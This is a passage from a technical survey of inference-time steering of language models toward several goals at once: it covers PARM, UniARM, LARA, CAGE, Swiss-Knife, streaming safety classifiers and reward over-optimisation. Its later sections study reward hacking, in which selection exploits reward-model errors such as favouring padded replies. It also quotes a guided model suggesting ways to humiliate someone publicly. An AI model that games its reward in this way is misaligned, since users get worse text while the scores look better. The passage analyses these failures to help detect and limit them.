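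Helpfulness and harmlessness don't always conflict. One test prompt was a request for instructions on posting a tweet that looked as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with the two criteria weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

### One scorer for all the weights

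When each criterion has its own scorer, every added criterion means another model to run at each token. The scorers also learn independently, so their weighted sum may not give the balance that the weights suggest. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single scorer that takes the weights as an input.

PARM builds on low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix. PARM puts a small square matrix between B and A, and part of it depends on the weights chosen for the criteria. This lets the same B and A produce a different adjustment for every setting of those weights. For any one setting, the extra matrix adds no flexibility, since B could absorb it. At each training step, the program draws random weights, computes GenARM's loss for each criterion, and minimises the weighted sum.

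Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM still mixes up what the criteria share with what is specific to each. Their scorer computes one set of shared features, then rescales and shifts them according to the criteria's weights. They also train it on an overall preference label derived from the weighted scores of the two replies.

The PARM and UniARM papers both tested Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF at 11 settings of the weights, using open-source reward models to score the replies. Replies could be up to 1,024 tokens long in the PARM test and up to 512 in the UniARM test.

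| Method | Hypervolume, PARM test | Mean inner product, PARM test | Hypervolume, UniARM test | Mean inner product, UniARM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.2 | 3.58 |

The ranking by hypervolume is the same in both tests. The mean inner product is less stable, since GenARM's value more than doubled between tests. UniARM may have had an advantage, because its training labels came from open-source reward models like those that scored the results. Most of its lead seems to come from the new design, since it still reached 123.5 without the extra training on overall labels.

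UniARM's lead over earlier methods narrows when the same reward models guide a larger model. On Alpaca-65B, Xie and colleagues measured hypervolumes of 131.8 for UniARM, 120.9 for PARM and 111.7 for GenARM.

The time saved depends on the size of the scorers. When Lin and colleagues used 1.1-billion-parameter scorers to guide Llama-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 with GenARM. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter scorers to guide a 13-billion-parameter model, generating 128 tokens took 8.7 seconds with either PARM or UniARM and 18.6 with GenARM.

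### Why weights need a common scale

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when their scores have different ranges. Suppose helpfulness scores for the candidates range from 0 to 10 and safety scores from 0 to 1. With weights of 0.5 each, helpfulness can change the total by up to 5 and safety by only 0.5, so the candidate with the highest helpfulness score almost always wins. Bradley-Terry training makes such mismatches likely, because it doesn't put separately trained reward models on a common scale.

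Karmakar and colleagues prove that a scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates. In their system, the typical standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness would have 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

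The remedy is to normalise each scorer's output before adding the scores together. For each set of candidates, the program subtracts the scorer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. When Karmakar and colleagues turned normalisation off, honesty fell by 0.25 and quality by 0.20 on scales from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed. The influence shares predict this order. However, the test also removed normalisation from a later step of their method, so differences in scale between the scorers may not explain the whole drop.

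If all the candidates in a set are about equally safe, normalising their safety scores within the set means dividing by a tiny standard deviation, which turns trivial differences into large ones. Normalising also removes information about how safe the candidates are in absolute terms, so a set of uniformly dangerous candidates looks the same as a set of uniformly harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues adjusted the scale by hand, varying GenARM's two weights so that the helpfulness weight plus 0.2 times the harmlessness weight always equalled 1. The harmlessness weight could therefore reach 5. In the PARM comparison, GenARM's weights summed to 1, so the harmlessness weight could not exceed 1. This may partly explain why GenARM's results bunched together in that comparison and matched the requested weights poorly.

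### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Even when the rewards are on a common scale, it's hard to predict what a weight of 0.4 on harmlessness will allow. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a good way to embarrass someone publicly. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the guided model suggested posting about the person without their knowledge and spreading a humiliating nickname. With 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, it still listed some methods, along with warnings.

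A developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm and ask for the most helpful replies within it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a frozen model. Its method, LARA, starts from the penalised objective and adds a budget for harm:

maximise expected reward − (1/w) × KL(steered ‖ base), with average cost ≤ budget

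The best distribution under this limit is the usual steered distribution with reward − λ × cost as the score. So the method still uses a weighted sum, but the budget determines λ. Economists call such a λ a shadow price because it measures how much the objective would improve if the developer relaxed the limit slightly.

LARA finds λ as follows:

1. The base model writes 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts, and the two models score each reply for reward and cost.
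2. For a trial value of λ, the program weights each reply by exp(w × (reward − λ × cost)), relative to the other replies to the same prompt. The weighted average cost is an estimate of the average cost after steering.
3. If the estimate is over budget, the program tries a higher λ. If it is under budget, the program tries a lower one.
4. Each trial halves the remaining range. Starting from 0 to 2, ten trials narrow it to 0.002.

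This is a binary search, which works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. This average falls at a rate of w times the variance of the cost among steered replies. If the replies are already under budget at λ = 0, λ can stay at 0. The search is very fast because it reuses the same scored replies throughout. Chittepu and colleagues repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data in about two minutes, then chose a λ near the top of the resulting range to allow for differences between the calibration prompts and later ones.

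### What LARA achieved

Chittepu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. The main decoding method was best-of-20. For Llama, they varied the budget:

| Budget | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
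| −5.00 | none found | not applicable |

Average measured harm stayed within every limit that the model could meet. A sharp rise in λ, the weight on harm, shows that a limit is becoming unreasonable. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 increased λ tenfold, so the score depended almost entirely on harm.

Two 7-billion-parameter models scored each method's replies to 1,024 test prompts for helpfulness and harm. With a harm limit of −4 for Llama, LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance among the methods that leave the base model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a variant of DPO with a safety term, and about as harmless. Best-of-20 without a penalty for harm gave very harmful replies, while a penalty weight of 2 made them less helpful and hardly any safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under the same kind of limit, did best overall.

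GPT-4o mini's ratings of the same replies, however, barely differed between best-of-20 at λ = 0, at LARA's value and at 2. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two scoring models, so it may have been rating general quality in both cases. That is plausible, but it is also possible that changing λ mainly affected features that influence the specialised models' scores but not a general judge's ratings.

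### What the guarantee covers

LARA limits the average cost, which can hide rare but serious failures. If 99 replies have a cost score of −5 and one has a score of 50, the average is −4.45, which is within a budget of −4. The average is also taken across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable, so a budget of −4 has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different average costs.

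The paper also proves a bound on the error from using a limited sample, but the bound is very loose. For example, when rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, w is 1 and each prompt has 20 replies, the part of the bound that depends on the number of replies allows an error of more than 300 in the average cost. The measured costs are much better evidence that the calibration works.

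The theory also assumes that replies come from the exact steered distribution over whole replies, which best-of-n only approximates. Chittepu and colleagues recommend using an n at least as large as in calibration, because a smaller n stays closer to the base model, and the calibrated λ would then be too high.

The theory fits token-level decoding less well, so LARA's λ is only a reasonable starting point there. In the Llama tests, the specialised models scored ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q as less helpful than the unguided model but more harmless. GPT-4o mini rated CD-Q much better than the other two, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to CD-Q's training to predict future reward.

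Poor tuning may have contributed to the weak token-level results. All three methods used w = 2, although a suitable w depends on the scorer. Increasing λ at a fixed w can also widen the spread of the combined score, which strengthens the overall steering as well as the emphasis on safety.

### When improving one quality worsens another

Reply length is a simple example of a conflict that developers may not have intended. Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing blocks of text with their helpfulness and harmlessness scorer made replies longer, so they added their length scorer with a negative weight. The length reward is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens divided by 1,024, so doubling a reply's length always raises the reward by 0.69.

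The correction kept replies close to their original length, but it also lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the extra text may have been useful, or the judge may have preferred longer replies regardless of content. In either case, a win rate is easier to interpret when the lengths are similar. Longer replies are also a common sign that a model is exploiting its reward. The experiment needed no retraining, because the two scorers were separate and only the weight given to each changed.

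Guided image description has a similar conflict. If the score penalises objects that aren't in the picture, the model writes more cautious descriptions, which also name fewer of the objects that are there. Rewarding complete descriptions brings back some of the invented objects. A developer has to choose between the two errors based on the use. For example, invented objects may be worse in a medical report and missing ones in a search index.

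### Treating the criteria as players in a game

Two methods from 2026 replace the plain weighted sum. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. In its method, CAGE, each criterion is a party and the language model is the agent.

At every token, each criterion assigns a bonus to each of the 50 most likely candidates. The bonus ranges from zero to the criterion's weight times its reward for that candidate. The model then raises the probability of candidates with high total bonuses, with a KL penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. A criterion's score rises when the model favours tokens to which it gives a high reward, but its bonuses are subtracted from that score, which keeps them no larger than necessary. The program adjusts each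 criterion's bonuses in turn until they settle.

Chen and colleagues prove that the outcome of CAGE maximises a weighted sum minus two penalties. The first is the usual KL penalty, multiplied by the number of criteria. The second grows when the probability of any candidate falls far below its original level. CAGE can therefore be seen as a more cautious weighted sum. Suppose there are two criteria and two equally likely tokens, whose weighted scores are 1 and 0. With Chen and colleagues' setting, a plain weighted sum would give the better token a probability above 99.9%, while CAGE would give it about 75%.

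In the safety test on Alpaca-7B, CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for MOD, 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. Much of this lead may come from the choice of reward models, because CAGE steered with the same two reward models that scored the results, while GenARM and PARM used their own scorers. In a fairer comparison, a version of CAGE with a PARM-style scorer reached 177, still well above PARM.

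CAGE's gain almost disappeared on the task with three criteria, where its hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17. The improvement was mainly in settings that combined helpfulness with one other criterion. On the safety test, MOD, GenARM and PARM ranked in the reverse of the order that Lin and colleagues had found, which is another reason not to compare hypervolumes from different papers.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

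Karmakar and colleagues propose comparing candidates with each other instead of picking the one with the highest total score. In Swiss-Knife, a small model drafts seven candidates for the next step. Three scorers, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rate each candidate and estimate how uncertain the rating is. The program normalises and weights the scores, then runs a five-round tournament that gives each candidate a chess-style rating. It then picks a winner at random, with better odds for candidates with high tournament ratings and high scores.

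The higher-scoring candidate in a match is more likely to win, but not certain to. If two candidates score 1.0 and 0.8, the first has a 59% chance of winning when each score has an uncertainty of 0.6, and a 92% chance when the uncertainty is 0.1. A small scoring error therefore shifts the odds slightly, whereas it could change the choice if the program always took the highest score.

The main test used 120 prompts and seven weight settings, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, so it is low if any one of them is low.

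| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unguided | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-n (n = 7) | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Swiss-Knife was the only method that improved on the unguided model in both quality and honesty, and it refused slightly fewer prompts (27.5% compared with 29.9%). The tournament may not account for all of the improvement, because the drafts came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct instead of the baseline model, and Qwen's instruction training could have raised the quality.

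The weights had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 at two mixed settings. The overall score varied by 0.028 across the settings, about as much as for the unguided model, which doesn't use the weights. So Swiss-Knife produced good replies in this test but gave developers little control over the balance.

A smaller test on 125 prompts compared the uncertain matches with a version in which the higher score always won. The uncertain matches lowered the average toxicity score from 0.089 to 0.047 and the number of highly toxic replies from nine to four. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates made no clear difference, so the estimates carried little information. The benefit seems to come from making the choice less sensitive to small differences in score.

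Swiss-Knife is also slow, generating 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unguided model, 8.1 for MOD and 4.1 for ARGS. For developers who need to adjust the balance, there is better evidence that PARM and UniARM respond to the weights, and each runs only one scorer.

### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

Unlike these methods, a streaming safety classifier puts a firm limit on an individual reply. It estimates the risk of the text as the model generates it and ends the reply if that estimate is too high. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both include such classifiers.

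At each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the text is harmful or will become so. Like a prefix scorer, it has to score unfinished text. A reply that begins by naming two household chemicals could become a safety warning or a recipe for a poisonous gas. A low threshold stops the recipe sooner but also interrupts more warnings. Developers can delay the display by a few dozen tokens so that the classifier has time to flag harmful text before the user sees it.

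False refusals are the main problem, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier stops 95% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would correctly stop 95 and wrongly stop 999. Checking at every token makes this harder, because a single false alarm is enough to end a reply. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies would stop early. Real errors at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold still has to be set by the false-alarm rate per reply rather than per token.

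A classifier adds much less computation than token-level guidance because it reads only the text that the model wrote. If each were one tenth the size of the base model, a separate classifier would add roughly 10% to the computation, while a reward model scoring ten candidates per token would roughly double it.

Classifiers and steering can work together. Karmakar and colleagues noticed that drawing the winning candidate at random sometimes let through mildly harmful text where a refusal would have been right. They suggest removing candidates above a harm threshold before the draw. The weights then determine the balance among the remaining candidates. If none remain, the program can draft new ones or end the reply with a refusal.

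## Why too much optimisation makes the text worse

All the methods described so far choose text because it scores highly. Text can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has made a mistake, and stronger selection yields more of both kinds of text.

### The winner's curse

The score of a reply has two parts:

proxy reward = true reward + error

Suppose the base model writes three kinds of reply to a prompt, and the reward model overrates long, padded ones.

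| Kind of reply | Share of replies | True reward | Error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padded | 1% | −1 | 3 | 2 |

This reward model is exactly right about 99 replies in 100, and its average error is only 0.03. But best-of-n chooses a padded reply whenever the n replies include one.

| n | Chance that a padded reply wins | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Average error |
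|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 16% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 | 1.90 |

The true reward peaks at n = 17. From n = 62 onwards, the selected reply is worse on average than a randomly chosen one. The reward model doesn't change, but selection raises the average error from 0.03 to 1.90.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimising against a reward model to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The problem is also a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

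Not every error makes the text worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. If true reward and error both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy reward by 2.5 standard deviations of the true reward, and the true reward by 1.25. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but more selection still helps.
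- Extremal: the score stops tracking quality in unusual text. If longer replies were better throughout the training data, the reward model may overrate replies far longer than any it has seen.
- Causal: the reward model favours a feature that only accompanies quality. Informative replies tend to be long, but selecting for length doesn't add information.
- Adversarial: the language model actively manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

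Since regressional error of this kind can't make the true reward fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they measured mainly to extremal error.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the decline

Measuring the true reward at many strengths of optimisation would require a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

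With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold scores, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The true reward here is the gain over the base model. The constant α sets how fast this gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

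With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, so the curve peaks there, at a KL divergence of 4 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With ten replies, best-of-n achieves 83% of the possible gain. The curve is also flat near its peak, so choosing an n seven times too large loses only 5%. With these constants, a developer would run out of money for computation long before best-of-n did serious harm. With a less accurate reward model, the peak could occur at a much smaller n.

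Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Best-of-n stays close to the base model because its divergence grows only with log n, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the model the previous step produced. A divergence of 4 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

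Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly as size increased. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a base model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger base model didn't allow more optimisation.

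### What later measurements add

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated them with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and n went up to 8,192. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved.

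That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 therefore adds slightly more to the peak than going from 10,000 to 100,000, even though the second step needs ten times as many new comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the formula for the best steered distribution, which they applied to 8,192 sampled replies per prompt.

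Their theory gives a similar rule for how far to optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

A gold model can share errors with the proxies, and its scores may differ from what people want. Tasks with known answers avoid both problems. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in robotics, where selection increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores as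 n grew.

### One turning point, under certain conditions

Khalaf and colleagues study what shapes the curve of true reward can take. They rank the base model's replies by proxy reward and give each a percentile u from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies a reply's probability by n × u^(n−1), as in the KL calculation. Their theorem requires that more optimisation always shifts probability towards higher percentiles, multiplying each reply's probability by a factor that rises with u. Going from n = 2 to n = 4, for example, multiplies the probability at percentile u by 2u². Best-of-n meets this condition, and so does the formula for the best steered distribution over whole replies as w increases.

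Under the theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This leaves four patterns:

| Pattern | True reward as optimisation grows | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Keeps rising | Higher-scoring replies are better throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Higher-scoring replies are better, except near the top |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls, then rises | Higher-scoring replies are worse, except near the top |
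| Immediate decline | Keeps falling | Higher-scoring replies are mostly worse |

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only one of the four patterns is reward hacking. If the proxy ranks all replies correctly, the true reward never falls, even if the proxy's scores are otherwise inaccurate.

They also state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for replies between the 40th and 80th percentiles of the proxy reward and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives an average true reward of 0.41 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 2, 0.18 at n = 15 and 0.63 at n = 100, so the average changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy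 percentile rises. The example with padded replies meets this condition, so its average true reward can't rise again after n = 17.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach similar patterns for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, the average scores mostly decide this. When n is large, the highest scores in each group matter more, and a wider spread produces higher ones. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, reward hacking occurs when correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

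n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up at about n = 3,000 if their standard deviation is 1.25, but at about n = 7 if it is 1.5. Yet a correct answer outscores a wrong one almost as often in the second case (71% of the time) as in the first (73%). Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, is therefore a very poor indicator of how much optimisation the model can withstand. The formula behind these values of n is only approximate, especially for an n as small as 7, and it doesn't give the exact peak.

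### When errors have heavy tails

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep the text where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the highest scores are all errors. Only one reply in a billion then scores above 1,000. A steered model that writes such replies 1% of the time raises its average score by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead writes replies that score above a million, once in 100,000 times, the average also rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of the replies are unchanged, so the true reward has hardly changed.

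This doesn't work when the scores have light tails. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), getting 1% of replies to score above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such steered models exist, though a given decoding method won't necessarily find one. If the reward were perfectly heavy-tailed, the sum Z in the formula for the best steered distribution would be infinite for any w above 0. Real replies have finite scores, so the practical question is whether the scores are heavy-tailed over the range that optimisation can reach.

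Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that extreme scores are rare in the two reward models they examined, which were based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The models' scores for text written by Llama 7B looked close to a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

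Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the wider pattern, in which optimisation is useful while the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

If the reward models Gao and colleagues used were light-tailed too, this doesn't explain the decline they found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. For instance, a reward model might score excellent replies exactly but score mediocre ones too high or too low. The highest scores would then go to mediocre replies with large positive errors, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

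Other penalties react differently to rare, extreme replies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence, also limits how far heavy-tailed scores can rise. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 nats for scores above 1,000 to 18.4 nats for scores above a million, while KL divergence falls almost to zero.

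### When the base model rarely writes good replies

A KL penalty can also fall short when scores have no extreme values. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace this to coverage, which describes how readily the base model writes the replies that a better model would write:

coverage coefficient = average of better(y) / base(y) over replies y from the better model

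If the better model always gives one reply that the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient is 1,000. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

Coverage matters because developers measure a reward model's accuracy mostly on replies that the base model often writes. Suppose its typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could still be wrong by 0.32 about a reply that occurs once in 1,000 times, because 0.32² / 1,000 is about 0.01². Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method, there are cases where the result falls short of the better model by at least

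¼ × √(coverage coefficient) × typical error

In this example the shortfall is 0.08, and more computation can't reduce it, because the scores don't show which rare replies the reward model has rated wrongly.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a good reply is more likely to be among the candidates. The other is proportional to √n × typical error, because more candidates bring in rarer replies, on which the reward model's errors can be larger. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at about this rate. These are worst cases, and a real reward model may do much better.

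Earlier work also shows that the best distribution under a KL penalty can fall short of the best achievable result at every guidance strength. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities. Making a rare reply 1,000 times more likely therefore adds only 6.9 nats multiplied by its new probability, even though the reward model may be badly wrong about that reply. Huang and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the ratio itself, which is a form of pessimism about rare replies.

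In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at a given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What applies to token-by-token steering

Most of this theory and evidence concerns whole replies.

| Result | Does it cover steering at each token? |
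|---|---|
| The curves measured by Gao and colleagues | Not tested. They list steering like that of Krause and colleagues as future work. |
| At most one turning point | Not proved. Normalising at each token can change the probabilities of two equally high-scoring replies by different factors. |
| Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty | Proved for any model that writes one token at a time. |
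| Poor coverage limits every method | Yes, if everything the decoder knows about quality comes from the same reward model. |

Beyond these results, there are good reasons to expect over-optimisation in token-level steering, though they are inferences.

First, selection happens at every step. Suppose ten candidate tokens are equally good and equally likely, and the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Greedy choice picks a token whose score is too high by 0.15 on average. A 128-token reply involves up to 128 such choices, whereas best-of-n involves one. The errors don't simply add up, because the whole prefix is scored again at the next step, but a consistent bias can compound.

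Secondly, each chosen token becomes part of the next prefix. Token-level steering can therefore build a reply that the base model would practically never write, whereas best-of-n can return only replies that the base model wrote in full. In the earlier worked example, steering at w = 2 picked token C, which had a probability of about 9%. Ten such choices in a row have a combined probability of about 1 in 26 billion. A scorer trained on ordinary replies probably had no training examples like the resulting prefix, so extremal error is more likely, yet its scores still steer the choice of the next token.

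Thirdly, strengthening the guidance by doubling w requires no extra computation, whereas going from n = 147 to n = 1,000 requires about seven times as many replies. A developer can therefore raise w past the peak without seeing any increase in computation.

As expected, SyRuP's learned reward improved replies at a small weight and made them much worse at large ones. The experiment used one small model, and another model judged the replies. The results don't show whether the reward model scored unfamiliar prefixes inaccurately or its scores simply outweighed the base model's probabilities, which favour fluent text.

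### How training on the reward differs

Reinforcement learning can exploit the same errors, but it stores the result in the model's weights. If the reward model overrates a habit such as padding, that habit then appears in replies to every user. Removing it requires reverting to an earlier version or retraining, whereas steering only requires lowering w.

The two methods probably exploit different errors in the reward model as well. Training favours habits that raise the score over many prompts. Steering searches separately for each reply, so it can also exploit an error that occurs with only one prompt.

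Developers who train on the reward often collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the kind of text the model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into several rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the true reward by β × d × log(number of rounds). Four rounds would add 1.39βd, and sixteen would add twice that. Gao and colleagues didn't test their assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. New comparisons could also help with steering if developers collect them on steered text and retrain the scorer, but each change to w or k can produce prefixes that the new data doesn't cover.

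## Detecting over-optimisation in practice

Steering can raise the reward model's score without improving the text, so developers can't detect over-optimisation from that score alone. They have to increase the steering strength step by step and look for the point where other measures of quality stop improving.

### The sweep over w in ARGS

Khanov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-7B. They used greedy ARGS at several values of w, with k = 10 and k = 40, and measured average reward, diversity and coherence. Average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. At w = 0.5 and w = 1, coherence stayed close to that of ordinary greedy decoding, but it dropped when w was too large. Diversity was generally higher with guidance than without, so measuring diversity alone would not have revealed a problem.

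The fall in average reward is surprising, because the same reward model guided the text and graded it. In best-of-n, the average guiding score can't fall as n grows, since an extra candidate never lowers the highest score. But ARGS chooses each token by the score of the unfinished reply, and the best next step doesn't always lead to the best finish. Suppose a prefix can continue with token A or token B:

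| Token | Log-probability | Reward of the prefix | Reward of the finished reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

At w = 1, greedy ARGS picks A, which totals 0.1 against −0.2 for B. At w = 3, it picks B, which totals 1.8 against 1.3 for A, and the finished reply gets a lower reward. Khanov and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a high w favours short-term reward. Misleading prefix scores may also have contributed.

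A fall in the guiding score shows that w is too high, but the fall is a failure of search rather than a sign of over-optimisation. Over-optimisation can begin at a much lower w, while the guiding score is still rising, so choosing the w with the highest average reward, as Khanov and colleagues did, can't detect it.

### Choosing a judge

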